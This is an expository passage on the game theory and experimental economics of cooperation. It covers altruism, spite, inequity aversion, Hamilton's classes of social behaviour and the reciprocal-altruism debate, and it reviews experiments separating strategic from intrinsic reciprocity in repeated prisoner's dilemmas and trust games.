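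Spite makes cooperation harder to sustain, but stable cooperation doesn't rule it out. A mildly spiteful player can still cooperate in a long enough match. At δ = 0.8, a player with w = −0.2 values cooperating throughout at 60 and defecting from the start at 57, because she likes her own earnings more than she dislikes her partner's. Only a player with w = −1, who cares about nothing but the difference between their payoffs, would defect however high the continuation probability.

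Altruism and inequity aversion affect the stricter threshold differently. Altruism lowers it, partly because an altruist who meets a defector takes some pleasure in the defector's 25. Inequity aversion never lowers it in this game as long as α is at least as large as β, because the fear of falling behind is then at least as strong as guilt. *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences* (Duffy and Muñoz-García, 2013) reports that estimates of α tend to be two to three times as high as those of β. In that case, a fair-minded player needs a longer match than a selfish one before she will risk cooperating at even odds. Kölle and colleagues also find that inequity aversion can make cooperation more or less robust to doubt about the partner.

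### When players do not know each other's concerns

In their 2012 paper, Duffy and Muñoz-García also showed that fair-minded players can sustain cooperation under more conditions if they know each other's preferences. Their later paper examines a two-round game in which only one player's preferences are hidden. Both players know that one of them is fair-minded enough to return cooperation. The other may be fair-minded or may care little about fairness, and only he knows which.

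With the payoffs used here, a selfish player in his position earns 25 + 10 = 35 if he defects in the first round and reveals that he is selfish. If he cooperates first and defects in the second round, he earns 15 + 25 = 40. He therefore imitates a fair-minded player if his partner is confident enough of his goodwill to cooperate in the second round. Duffy and Muñoz-García call this the "backstabbing" equilibrium, and they prove that no equilibrium exists in which the two types behave differently in the first round. Neither his partner nor a researcher can therefore infer his motive from his first move.

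Here one player is known to be fair, which gives the other a selfish reason to cooperate, whereas in the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues both players may be selfish.

### Why kindness can weaken a threat

Concern for others reduces a player's temptation to defect. But Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruists have difficulty enforcing agreements, because they may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal.

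A selfish partner can exploit a player with w = 0.7 if he knows how much she cares about him. If he defects in every round, she values defecting too at 17 per round and cooperating at 17.5, so she keeps cooperating and he has no reason to stop defecting. He earns 25 in every round and she earns nothing. Two selfish players at δ = 0.8 could have earned 15 each per round, because each could credibly threaten to defect.

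Grim trigger can also fail between two altruists. Suppose the sucker's payoff were 4 instead of 0, and both players had w = 0.5. Each would still be tempted to exploit a cooperator, because defecting would yield 27 and cooperating 22.5. But against a defector, each would rather cooperate, which would yield 16.5 instead of 15. Neither would believe the other's threat to defect forever, so grim trigger could not sustain cooperation at any δ. For selfish players, the threshold would remain 0.67.

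Punishment may also hurt less among altruists. In an example from Bernheim and Stark that Alger and Weibull rework, each of two players owns a good and decides how much of it to keep. Each needs some of both goods, and they do best if each gives half away. If either breaks this agreement, the penalty is that both go back to what they would do without one. Selfish players would then keep 99%, the most the rules allow, and their payoffs would fall from 0.71 to 0.32. Altruists with w = 0.5 would keep only two thirds, and their payoffs would fall only to 0.69. The temptation to break the agreement is also smaller for altruists, but it shrinks less than the penalty does. Altruists therefore need a higher discount factor to sustain the agreement, about 0.39 compared with about 0.25 for selfish players.

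In the running example this last effect is absent, because mutual defection gives each player 10 whoever the players are. When two players have the same w, altruism below 2/3 always makes cooperation easier to sustain. For other games, we have to work out from the payoffs whether altruism helps.

### Where the motives predict different moves

The next table applies the models to five players in six situations. The fair-minded player has the median values, α = 1.2 and β = 0.5. In the first three situations, each player is certain that her partner follows grim trigger. In the next two, she is certain that he will cooperate in the round in question.

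| Situation | Selfish | Mild altruist, w = 0.2 | Strong altruist, w = 0.7 | Fair-minded | Mildly spiteful, w = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long match, δ = 0.8 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Same, but mutual cooperation pays him 20 and her 15 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Shorter match, δ = 0.6 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
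| Known last round | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| A move he will never learn of | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Partner who always defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

The long match with equal payoffs doesn't separate any of the motives, although people cooperate most in this kind of game. No other single situation identifies all five players either, but each player has a different pattern of behavior across the six. The last round and the hidden move isolate strong concern for others. The mild altruist defects in both, as a selfish player does, so a shorter match is needed to detect her.

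Unequal payoffs help distinguish altruism from fairness. A player who switches to cooperation at δ = 0.54 may have a w of 0.2 or a β of about 0.17, and we can't tell which from her choices when payoffs are equal. If mutual cooperation pays her partner 20, the altruist's threshold falls to 0.46 because her cooperation now helps him more, while the selfish threshold stays at 0.67. The fair-minded player in the table now values mutual cooperation at only 9, less than the 10 from mutual defection, so she won't cooperate at any δ. When Bland and colleagues ran a similar comparison, however, people cooperated about equally often with equal and unequal payoffs, as selfish players would. Reciprocators might also cooperate equally often in both cases, if they don't blame their partners for an inequality that the rules created.

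The same models also predict when a player will pay to harm her partner. Suppose she has just earned 0 to his 25 and can secretly pay 5 to reduce his earnings by 10. A selfish player refuses. A spiteful one pays if w is below −0.5, and an inequity-averse one pays if α is above 1, since the payment narrows the gap by 5. If both have earned 15, the spiteful player still pays, but the inequity-averse player refuses because paying would lower her own earnings and put her ahead of him.

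All these predictions assume that an inequity-averse player compares payoffs round by round. If she compares totals over the match, being exploited in round 3 leaves her 25 behind, and defecting on a cooperative partner in round 4 would make them equal again. She would then defect without guilt, and her defection would look the same as a selfish player's.

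## What exactly is being classified: the act, the strategy or the motive

How researchers classify a move also depends on whether they count payoffs by the round or over the whole match. Someone who calls cooperation "altruistic" may mean the effect of one act, the effect of a whole strategy over a match or a lifetime, or the player's motive. Some long disputes about cooperation arise because one writer means the effect and another means the motive.

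### Hamilton's four classes

Biologists usually classify social behaviour by its effect. In 1964 the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton sorted it by whether it raises or lowers the fitness of the actor and of the recipient, where fitness is roughly the number of offspring that survive to adulthood. He named selfishness and altruism in that work and added spite in 1970. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) proposed "mutual benefit" for the remaining class, in which both gain, because biologists were already using "cooperation" and "mutualism" in other senses.

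| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Actor gains | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| Actor loses | Altruism | Spite |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that people in everyday life call an act altruistic only if the actor consciously intended to help, but that biologists don't require this intention. They can even speak of legume plants punishing the bacteria that live with them.

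Hamilton's classes depend on effects over a whole lifetime. To apply them to the game in our running example, we can count money instead of offspring and compare cooperating with defecting. In round 1, cooperating costs the player 10 and gives her partner 15. Over the whole match, the effects also depend on how he responds. The next table gives the average effects of following grim trigger instead of always defecting.

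| What is counted | Effect on her | Effect on him | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 only | −10 | +15 | Altruism |
| Match at δ = 0.8, partner follows grim trigger | +10 | +35 | Mutual benefit |
| Match at δ = 0.6, partner follows grim trigger | −2.5 | +22.5 | Altruism |
| Match at δ = 0.8, partner always defects | −10 | +15 | Altruism |

Her first move is the same in every row. It is altruistic when judged by that round alone, but mutually beneficial over the whole match if δ = 0.8 and her partner plays grim trigger. In the last row, a selfish player may have chosen grim trigger because she expected her partner to cooperate. Her strategy then counts as altruistic by its effect over the match, even though she cared only about her own earnings.

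The label also depends on what one compares. If both players cooperate instead of both defecting, each gains 5 per round, so the outcome benefits both even though each player's act of cooperation lowers that player's own payoff for the round. *The Limits of Our Explanation*, a paper on cooperation in bacteria, uses "mutual benefit" mainly for such outcomes, while Hamilton's scheme applies the term to one individual's behaviour.

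### The dispute over "reciprocal altruism"

Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, explained how natural selection could favour unrelated individuals who take turns helping each other. He applied his model to birds' warning calls, to people, and to cleaning symbioses, in which one animal removes parasites from another. He defined altruistic behaviour as behaviour that helps an organism that is not a close relative and apparently harms the helper.

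West and colleagues object that the cost of helping is only temporary. An individual who doesn't help now will not receive help later, so helping raises the helper's own lifetime fitness and should be classified as mutual benefit. Hamilton also thought Trivers had chosen the wrong name in "reciprocal altruism". West and colleagues would prefer "reciprocity" but doubt that biologists will give up the older term.

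Their main argument for counting over a lifetime is that altruism and mutual benefit need different evolutionary explanations. If helping costs an individual offspring over her whole life, a gene for helping can spread only if the help goes to others who carry the gene, usually relatives. Kappeler and van Schaik (2006), in *Cooperation in Primates and Humans*, give the condition, known as Hamilton's rule, as

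Br > C,

where B is the benefit to the recipient, C is the cost to the actor, and r is the chance that they share the same version of a gene by common descent. If the payoffs in the running game were offspring, selection would favour cooperating in a single round only if 15r were more than 10, so r would have to exceed 2/3. Full siblings, with an r of 1/2, would not qualify. A favour that the recipient will repay can spread between complete strangers.

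The threshold of 2/3 is the same for r, which measures shared genes, as for w, the weight an altruistic player puts on her partner's payoff. But relatedness and concern for others can occur separately, since an animal can help a sibling without caring about it and a person can care about a stranger.

There is still a good reason to classify by the act. A player who cooperates first gives up 10 before she knows whether her partner will return the favour. Kappeler and van Schaik describe this delay as an opportunity for exploitation, because a partner who has already benefited may fail to take his turn. A label based only on the match total would hide this risk. West and colleagues acknowledge that lifetime effects are hard to measure, and that describing immediate effects can be better when nobody can observe the later ones, but they warn against calling those immediate effects altruism.

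Researchers still use these terms inconsistently. Kappeler and van Schaik report that researchers now generally say "reciprocity", but they still describe it as an exchange of altruistic acts. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* defines altruism as a net cost to lifetime fitness, but says that reciprocity can sustain it. By that definition, fully repaid help is not altruism. Carter (2014), in *The reciprocity controversy*, attributes many misunderstandings in this field to the difference between everyday meanings and definitions based on lifetime effects.

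### Why an evolved benefit does not settle the motive

Someone who studies motives can accept all of Hamilton's classes and still say that a person who helps a friend acts out of affection. Biologists distinguish how a behaviour works from why it evolved. West and colleagues illustrate this with Niko Tinbergen's research on black-headed gulls, which remove broken eggshells from their nests. A gull is more likely to remove an object if it is light, frilly-edged, and white or egg-coloured. The behaviour evolved because it makes predators less likely to find the chicks, but a gull can do it without knowing this.

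In people, too, the evolutionary benefit of helping is distinct from the motive. Jaeggi, Burkart and Van Schaik (2010), in *On the psychology of cooperation in humans and other primates*, write that helping usually increases the helper's fitness, while a set of psychological rules produces the behaviour. Trivers thought that emotions such as gratitude, sympathy and guilt had evolved to regulate exchanges of help. On his account, a person who returns a favour out of gratitude may be entirely sincere, even if gratitude evolved because it benefited those who felt it.

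Sincere concern for others can earn players more money. In the running game at δ = 0.6, two selfish players defect throughout and earn 25 each on average. Two mild altruists with w = 0.2 can sustain cooperation because each also cares about the other's payoff, and they earn 37.5 each. This advantage depends on whom they meet. A selfish player who convinces an altruist to start with grim trigger, and then always defects, earns 40. Concern can therefore spread only if altruists can find or recognise one another often enough.

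West and colleagues similarly explain why people cooperate and punish when they will never meet again. A tendency to do so may have benefited people on average, although it brings no benefit in an isolated encounter. They cite a brain-imaging experiment in which punishing people who failed to cooperate activated an area associated with reward. This suggests that people punish because they find it satisfying, but it doesn't explain why punishment became satisfying.

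Woodward's *Social Preferences in Experimental Economics* (2008) describes a more sceptical argument from the economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson, who suggest that people bring habits from repeated dealings into the laboratory and apply them to games played once. If so, their cooperation may reflect a habit that normally serves their own interests. Defenders of social preferences reply that people behave differently when the same partner will return or when others will know their record, so they aren't simply treating every game as repeated. But this doesn't rule out a weaker habit that people adjust to the situation. It also doesn't affect the evolutionary argument, since sincere concern and unthinking habit could both have evolved because they benefited the people who had them.

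Preconceptions may also affect the dispute. Brunnander quotes the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who complained in 1983 that many people have a strong bias towards seeing selfish motives behind all behaviour. A benefit to the actor's genes is poor evidence of a selfish motive, because natural selection can favour concern for others as easily as self-interested calculation.

### Intrinsic, instrumental and strong reciprocity

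Economists call reciprocity intrinsic if a player returns kindness or unkindness because she values doing so, and instrumental if she does it for later gain. The conditional cooperator in the five-round example is an intrinsic reciprocator, and the selfish player following grim trigger is an instrumental one. Intrinsic reciprocity is narrower than intrinsic cooperation, which also includes unconditional kindness.

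Intrinsic and instrumental reciprocity are easy to confuse with direct and indirect reciprocity. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, calls reciprocity "direct" when the person who rewards or punishes was affected by the original act, and "indirect" when she only observed it. Either kind can be intrinsic or instrumental.

Strong reciprocity is a bolder claim about people in general. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, whom West and colleagues quote, define it as a predisposition to reward people who cooperate and follow norms, and to punish those who violate them. They argue that it gives people a powerful incentive to cooperate even when they meet only once and have no reputation to gain. Strong reciprocators give up something to reward and punish others, and they need not expect anything in return. Woodward notes, for example, that some people in public goods experiments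 pay to punish even in the final round.

Some supporters of strong reciprocity add that self-interest cannot explain how it evolved. The economist Herbert Gintis described strong reciprocators as raising the fitness of unrelated people at a cost to themselves. West and colleagues reply that his model compares the reciprocator with other members of her group and so leaves out the benefits she shares with them. In their simplest example, one member of a pair puts some of her resources into something worth three times as much, which the two share equally. If she puts in 10, she gets 15 back, a gain of 5, while her partner gains 15. She gains less than he does but is still better off than if she had done nothing.

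The same can happen in a public goods game where contributing loses money. Suppose each of five people has one unit, and only one of them contributes hers. Her contribution is tripled and split equally, so everyone gets 0.6. She ends up with 0.6 and the others with 1.6 each. In a second group of five, nobody contributes and everyone keeps 1. West and colleagues assume that groups with more resources reproduce more successfully, and they calculate each person's fitness by multiplying her share of her group's resources by the group's success. If the second group, which is poorer, is a third as successful as the first, the contributor's fitness is 0.6/7, or about 0.086, while each person in the second group has a fitness of 1/5 × 1/3, or about 0.067. The contributor ends up with less than anyone else in her group, but contributing still raises her fitness.

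This argument challenges the claim that strong reciprocity evolved at a net cost to the individual, but not the claim that people reward and punish without expecting a return. West and colleagues are also cautious about the evolutionary models, because the simulations do not show how much of the spread of punishment came from benefits to the punisher and how much from benefits to others with the same genes.

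### A rule for labelling, applied to four cases

A researcher who uses a word such as "altruistic" or "spiteful" should state whether it describes an act, a strategy or a motive. The researcher should also state the time span, which may be a round, a match or a lifetime, or, for a motive, how far ahead the actor was looking. Finally, the researcher should state what counts as a gain or loss, and whether the measure is the actor's own total or the actor's position relative to others.

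The same act can be classified differently depending on whether its effects are measured in money or in offspring. *Evolution, cooperation and kinds of altruism* (2007) points out that research on cooperation mostly measures money, food or status. We can record how much someone gives to charity, but it is much harder to find out whether the gift raises her fitness by improving her reputation.

Utility is a poor measure of whether an act was altruistic. In the last round, a player with w = 0.7 prefers cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting him. If we counted utility, she would gain from cooperating, as would anyone who deliberately chose what they preferred. No deliberate act could then be altruistic, however much money the person gave up. Utility describes what she cares about, so it belongs in a description of her motive.

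The table applies the rule to four cases from the running game. The two middle columns count each player's own money.

| Case | Effect in the round | Effect over a longer span | Motives that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Altruism when cooperating, selfishness when defecting | Mutual benefit over a match with another tit-for-tat player at δ = 0.8 | Self-interest or conditional cooperation |
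| Cooperating in a known last round | Altruism | Altruism over the match | Strong concern for the partner, or principle |
| Costly punishment | Spite | Depends on the chance of restoring cooperation | Deterrence, retribution or spite |
| Helping while observed | Altruism | Mutual benefit if others repay it often enough | Concern, reputation or both |

When a tit-for-tat player retaliates, she gains 10 in that round and her partner loses 15, so the move is selfish if classified by its effect. *Persistence in repeated games encourages the evolution of spite* (Kurokawa, 2024) classifies moves this way, and describes a retaliatory strategy as altruistic towards a partner who behaved altruistically. Over the whole match, tit-for-tat can benefit both players. But a tit-for-tat player never earns more than her partner, because she exploits him only after he has exploited her, so someone who counted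 relative earnings might call the strategy altruistic. The moves alone do not reveal a motive, and in the model by Kreps and colleagues, the player who can only play tit-for-tat doesn't need one.

A player who cooperates in the last round gives up 10 that no later round can repay, so her act is altruistic in money over both the round and the match. If she understood the game and expected no reward outside it, her cooperation was intrinsic, whether she cared about her partner or acted on principle. We don't know whether the disposition behind her choice leaves her with fewer offspring over a lifetime. Woodward would also require some stability across situations before calling her reason a social preference, and found little evidence that people are consistent in this way.

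In the earlier example of costly punishment, a player pays 5 to take 10 from her partner, and restoring cooperation would be worth 20 on average to each of them. If punishing raises the chance of restoring cooperation by less than 25 percentage points, both lose on average, and the punishment counts as spite over the whole match. If it raises the chance by between 25 and 50 points, she gains and he loses, so it counts as selfishness. Above 50 points, both gain. Her motive could be retribution in all three cases. West and colleagues therefore object to calling punishment "altruistic" without a detailed analysis of who gains from it.

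Suppose a player cooperates in a known last round while her next partner watches. She loses 10 in the current match. If this persuades the observer to cooperate throughout a new match at δ = 0.8, she can expect 75 from that match instead of 50 from mutual defection. Helping therefore increases her expected total payoff over the two matches if it raises the chance that the observer cooperates by more than 40 percentage points. But this gain doesn't prove that she helped in order to get it, since she might have helped her current partner even if nobody had been watching.

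## Removing the future to see whether cooperation stops

A player who helps in front of an observer might also have helped without one. A researcher can test this by keeping the player's partner and their shared history the same, removing anything the player could gain later, and seeing whether she still cooperates.

Stopping when the last round is announced doesn't show that a player cooperated out of self-interest, because a conditional cooperator may also stop if the announcement leads her to expect defection. A better test removes the future benefit of cooperating without making her guess what her partner is about to do.

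### Choosing in advance for the last round

Reuben and Suetens tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other replies. In 2007 they recruited 180 people at Tilburg University and put them into fixed pairs. Each pair played one match, which had a 0.6 probability of continuing after each round. Each player earned 22 points per round if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 33 and the cooperator 10.

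Thirty pairs played the main version, in which players chose their moves without knowing whether the round was the last. The first mover chose one move in case the match continued and one in case it ended. The second mover made four choices, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection for each case. The computer then revealed whether the match would continue and carried out the choices that applied.

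Suppose a second mover would return cooperation if the match continued but defect on a cooperator if it ended. Her partner's move and their history are the same in both cases, so she returns cooperation only because of what may follow. Reuben and Suetens call this strategy reputation building. If she would return cooperation in both cases and would always answer defection with defection, they call her strategy strong reciprocity.

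| Second mover's strategy | Reply to cooperation if the match continues | Reply to cooperation in the last round | Share of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 44% |
| Reputation building | Cooperate | Defect | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Cooperate | Cooperate | 6% |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 5% |
| Other | Varies | Varies | 13% |

Among the second movers' cooperative moves, 57% came from reputation building, 17% from always cooperating and 14% from strong reciprocity. Reuben and Suetens conclude that most cooperation in repeated games is strategic. The direction is clear, but the smaller shares are very uncertain, since 6% of 30 second movers is about two people.

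The 6% also leaves out some people who would return cooperation at the end. Counting every strategy, second movers chose to return cooperation 48% of the time if the match continued and 21% of the time if it ended. The 21% is still well below the 44% that Kölle and colleagues found in a single game. The payoffs may explain part of the gap, because they affect how strong a player's concern for others must be for her to return cooperation in the last round. In Reuben and Suetens's last round, a second mover who returned cooperation gave up 11 points to give her partner 12 more. An altruist would do this only if her w was above 0.92, and an inequity-averse player only if her β was above 0.48. In the running game, which uses Kölle and colleagues' payoffs, the cut-offs are 0.67 and 0.4.

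The payoffs also affect whether a selfish player benefits from building a reputation. With these payoffs, two selfish players who know each other to be selfish can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 0.61, so Reuben and Suetens's choice of 0.6 is just low enough to rule it out. They chose 0.6 to imitate matches of known length, in which a selfish player cooperates only if she thinks her partner may be someone who cooperates for other reasons. They calculate that reputation building benefits a selfish second mover if more than 2.8% of first movers would keep cooperating, even in the last round, with someone who had cooperated with them. In the running game at δ = 0.6, that share would have to be about one in six. Against the first movers in the experiment, reputation building earned an expected 48.0 points, almost the same as the 48.1 from constant defection.

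People might behave differently when they plan for a last round than when they are in one. Reuben and Suetens therefore ran two control versions with 30 pairs each. In one, they told both players before each round whether it was the last. In the other, the second mover also saw the first move before she replied. Mutual cooperation made up 16% to 19% of outcomes in each of the three versions, and they found no significant differences between the versions. But the samples were too small to rule out moderate differences. In the last round, second movers returned cooperation 21% of the time in the main version and 27% and 13% in the two controls, though the 13% comes from only eight pairs.

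### What the drop at the end consists of

The same data show why cooperation falls in the last round. In the main version, the cooperation rate was 32.9 percentage points lower in the last round than in earlier ones. Second movers who had been cooperating strategically accounted for 13.6 points of this drop, and second movers reacting to the first movers' defection accounted for another 0.8 points.

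The remaining 18.6 points came from first movers. In 42% of their strategies, they cooperated if the match continued and defected if it ended. Reuben and Suetens attribute this to the first movers' expectations, since almost no second mover would have cooperated after a first mover defected. The first movers were right to expect defection, but conditional cooperators respond to that expectation just as selfish players do, so more than half of the endgame effect is weak evidence about the motives of the people who produced it.

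In most experiments with a known last round, both players choose at the same time, so each must guess what the other will do. *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) compared two such settings at the University of Iowa. In one, 40 people each played 20 single games, paired so that nothing they did could affect how later partners behaved. In the other, 30 people first played ten single games and then two matches of exactly ten rounds, each with one partner. Points determined the chance of winning a dollar in each round. Players got 800 points each if both cooperated and 350 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 1,000 and the cooperator got none.

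| Setting | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Single games, first ten | 38% |
| Single games, last ten | 22% |
| First ten-round match, all rounds | 52% |
| Second ten-round match, all rounds | 57% |
| Ten-round matches, last round only | 23% |

Cooperation stayed above 50% through round 9, then fell to 14 of 60 choices (23%) in round 10. This is almost the same as the rate among practised strangers, and Dal Bó also found similar rates in final rounds and single games. Removing future rounds therefore lowers cooperation with a familiar partner to about the level between strangers.

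Neither reputation nor altruism alone explains how cooperation changed over the ten rounds. Even the version of the reputation model that allows the most cooperation predicts that selfish players start defecting early, with cooperation falling from almost 70% in round 1 to below 10% by round 5. Only three of the 30 pairs were consistent with that model. If only altruists cooperated, those paired together would recognise each other in round 1 and cooperate to the end, so cooperation would not drop in round 10. More than 70% of the players would also have to be altruists to keep cooperation above 50% in the middle rounds, because it would survive only when two altruists met. In the last ten single games, Cooper and colleagues classified five of 40 people as altruists. A model with both altruists and selfish players who imitate them was consistent with about 30% of pairs, but it also failed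 to predict when cooperation fell.

Many people seem to decide in advance when to stop cooperating. Reuben and Suetens (2018), in *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, summarise the meta-analysis by Embrey and colleagues as showing that most players settle on returning cooperation up to a certain round and defecting from then on. A player who plans to stop in round 8 understands that the future matters, but she has not followed backward induction to round 1.

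### Accepting losses as favours

Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, used a game in which being generous means accepting a loss. In each round, chance determines a payoff for each player. The payoffs always add up to more than zero, but one may be negative. Both players decide at the same time whether to accept. If both accept, they receive the payoffs. If either refuses, both get nothing. Over a long match, both players can gain by accepting losses for each other's benefit.

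Suppose that if both players accept, one loses 20 and her partner gains 60. In the last round, a selfish player in her position refuses. An altruist who gives her partner's payoff half the weight of her own (w = 0.5) accepts, because his gain of 60 is worth 30 to her, which is more than the 20 she loses. She doesn't have to guess what he will do, because if he refuses, they both get nothing whatever she chooses. So, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, expecting her partner not to cooperate gives her no reason to refuse.

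The motives also lead to different choices before the last round. For selfish players, Cabral and colleagues predict an equilibrium in which each player accepts any loss up to a fixed limit, as long as both have done so in every earlier round. The limit rises with δ and is zero when there is no future. The partner's gain in the round doesn't affect this limit, but it matters to the altruist, who would refuse to lose 20 if the partner gained only 30. A player who returns kindness would accept larger losses for a partner who had accepted large losses himself.

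In an earlier draft with the same title, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011) guaranteed at least six rounds before a random device could end the match. In two of their four treatments, they also told players when they had reached the last round. They classified 74.2% of their 132 participants as strictly selfish, 19.2% as having some altruistic or similar concern, and 3.7% as taking past kindness into account.

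In the published article, Cabral and colleagues still find the sacrifices broadly consistent with selfish players looking ahead, but report "a more subtle way in which past kindness affects behavior". Their selfish equilibrium does not predict this effect, because in it a partner who has always respected his limit gains nothing extra by having been especially generous. But the effect may reflect self-interest rather than gratitude. A player who sees her partner accept large losses may conclude that he will accept more of them later, which gives even a selfish player a reason to keep the exchange going.

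### A second meeting that nobody expected

A researcher can also remove the influence of the future by not telling participants that they will meet again. *You always meet twice* describes a trust-game experiment that did this, and an earlier version of the paper, *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?* (Johnsen and Kvaløy, 2014), gives the details. A sender had 100 units of money and could pass any part of it to a responder. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the responder chose how much to return. Everyone played once with each of four partners and then played with the same four again, with a reminder of what each pair had done. One group of 102 people knew the plan from the start. Another 94 knew that there would be a second part but learned what it was only after the first had ended.

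Johnsen and Kvaløy counted a responder as trustworthy if he returned more than the sender had passed. The figures cover only senders who passed some money and the responders who received it.

| | Expected a second meeting | Did not expect one |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy in the first meeting | 73% | 53% |
| Trustworthy in the second meeting | 34% | 62% |
| Sender's average return, first meeting | 48% | 5% |
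| Sender's average return, second meeting | −22% | 28% |

Responders who expected to meet the sender again were more trustworthy at first and much less trustworthy at the end. Those who did not expect another meeting were about as trustworthy in both meetings, and the rise from 53% to 62% was not statistically significant. Responders did not have to guess what the sender would do, because they had already received the money.

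Part of the difference in the second meeting comes from what senders had learned in the first. Responders in the surprise group had not expected to meet again, so senders could see who was trustworthy even with no expectation of gain, and could then trust those people again. For each extra unit a responder had returned in the first meeting, senders in this group passed about 0.49 units more in the second, compared with 0.37 in the group that had expected to meet again.

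But this can't explain the whole result. In the surprise group, 35% of pairs cooperated in both meetings, compared with 26% in the group that knew they would meet again. A standard reputation model predicts at least as much lasting cooperation in the second group. Johnsen and Kvaløy conclude that strategic reasons to be kind can crowd out sincere ones. They can't tell whether this happened because senders had no sincere kindness to reward or because responders had no way to show theirs.

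If so, the last round is a biased measure of intrinsic cooperation. In the group that expected a second meeting, 34% of responders were trustworthy in the last round, when they had nothing to gain, compared with 53% of the surprise group in their first meeting, when they had no reason to expect another. If the two groups were similar to begin with, having had a chance to gain by behaving well made some people less trustworthy once that chance had passed.

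### Hiding what a player does

Keeping players' behavior secret removes their strategic reason to cooperate without ending the game. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017), in *Evidence for strategic cooperation in humans*, told some people in a group game that their groupmates would be informed of how they behaved, which raised initial cooperation from 17% to 50%. Participants learned nothing during the game about their payoffs or others' behavior, so imitation, revenge or practice could not have caused the increase.

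The difference of 33 points fits strategic cooperation, in which people contribute to encourage others, but some of it may have other causes. People who care how they look would also contribute more when others can see it, even if they expected no change in the others' behaviour. Conditional cooperators could also have contributed more if they thought their groupmates had received the same message, because they would then have expected more from the group.

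We also can't assume that the initial cooperation level of 17% in secret reflects concern for others. Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that many individuals played as if they did not understand the game, and that these players made strategic cooperation harder to detect. When people would contribute the same amount whatever the rules, the difference between the two conditions shrinks, and cooperation in secret looks more altruistic than it is.

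### Reasons to stop other than selfishness

A player who defects in the last round isn't necessarily selfish, even if she knows her partner has cooperated. To examine this, Reuben and Suetens designed their 2018 experiment so that returning cooperation and then stopping could never maximise a second mover's earnings. At Northwestern University, 142 students played a game with one round and a 50% chance of a second, final round. Second movers chose their replies for both rounds in advance. Each player earned 37 points for mutual cooperation in one treatment and 30 in the other. In both treatments, players earned 50 points for exploiting a cooperator, 25 each for mutual defection and 9 for being exploited.

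The case for cooperating is strongest when the first mover cooperates and will continue only if the second mover does too. Even then, with the higher payoff for mutual cooperation, the second mover can expect 62 points from returning cooperation and then defecting, and 62.5 from always defecting. With the lower payoff, the totals are 55 and 62.5. A selfish player should therefore always defect, whatever she believes about her partner.

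Participants played this game once and then 15 more times with randomly chosen partners. In the last five games, returning cooperation in the first round and defecting in the second still made up 19% of second movers' strategies when mutual cooperation paid 37, and 6% when it paid 30. Returning cooperation in both rounds made up 14% in each treatment. Reuben and Suetens doubt that small mistakes that cost little explain why so many people stopped cooperating in the second round. Defecting in the first round and returning cooperation in the second earned more, but people chose it only 3% of the time.

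They suggest that players may be following a rule of thumb for building a reputation, which serves them well in daily life but not in this game. Or the players may care only moderately about their partners. In the running game with the same random ending, a selfish player who is sure of such a partner can expect 30 from always defecting and 27.5 from returning cooperation and then defecting. If she is inequity averse with a β between 0.2 and 0.4, she prefers the second strategy, because she feels guilty about exploiting her partner and waiting to defect halves the chance that she will do so. An altruist with a w between 0.25 and 0.67 would also wait.

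Reuben and Suetens's 2012 test would classify all these players as reputation builders. The label fits their cooperation, since they stop cooperating when no future rounds remain, but some of them may still care about their partners. Reuben and Suetens's finding that most cooperation is strategic is therefore compatible with widespread but moderate concern for others.

### Habit and error in the last round

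Some last-round cooperation may be a mistake. In the last ten single games of their experiment, Cooper and colleagues classified 85% of people as selfish, but these people still cooperated 14% of the time on average. If selfish players made as many mistakes in the last round of a match, mistakes alone would produce a cooperation rate of about 12%, or half the observed rate.

A failure to reason backwards could lead a selfish player to cooperate in round 8 or 9, because she doesn't see how defection in the last round undermines cooperation before it. It doesn't explain cooperation in round 10, because to defect then she only needs to know that no round follows. Habit is a more plausible explanation for round 10, since a player who has cooperated nine times with the same partner may do it once more without thinking.

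Reuben and Suetens asked for separate choices, which makes this kind of habit less likely. A second mover enters her reply for the last round alongside her reply for a continuing match, so she is unlikely to overlook the difference. Cooperation rates in the two cases already differed in the first round, before a pair had any history. In the 2012 experiment, second movers who chose a strategy that included cooperation in the last round chose another such strategy in the next round 75% of the time. Those who chose a strategy without last-round cooperation chose that type again 89% of the time. Random errors would not be this consistent, although a habit brought from outside the laboratory could be.

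The experiments leave different doubts about what a player's choice means when the later benefit is gone.

| Experiment | How the later benefit disappears | Does the player have to guess the partner's move? | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuben and Suetens, 2012 | Separate choices for the last round | Second movers do not | Few participants, who each played one match |
| Cabral and colleagues | Announced last round in two treatments | No | Habit from earlier rounds |
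| Johnsen and Kvaløy | Participants expect no second meeting | Responders do not | They know that a second part will follow |
| Burton-Chellew and colleagues | Groupmates will not learn of the choice | Yes | Misunderstanding, and concern for image |
| Cooper and colleagues | Known tenth round | Yes | Expected defection, habit and mistakes |

A last round against a robot would help to separate concern for others from habit and error. Duffy and colleagues found that some people have a persistent bias towards cooperation even when no human partner can benefit. Suppose 21% of second movers return a person's cooperation in the last round, and 12% of a similar group return the cooperation of a partner they know is a robot. Only the difference of 9 percentage points would be evidence that the human partner mattered to them.

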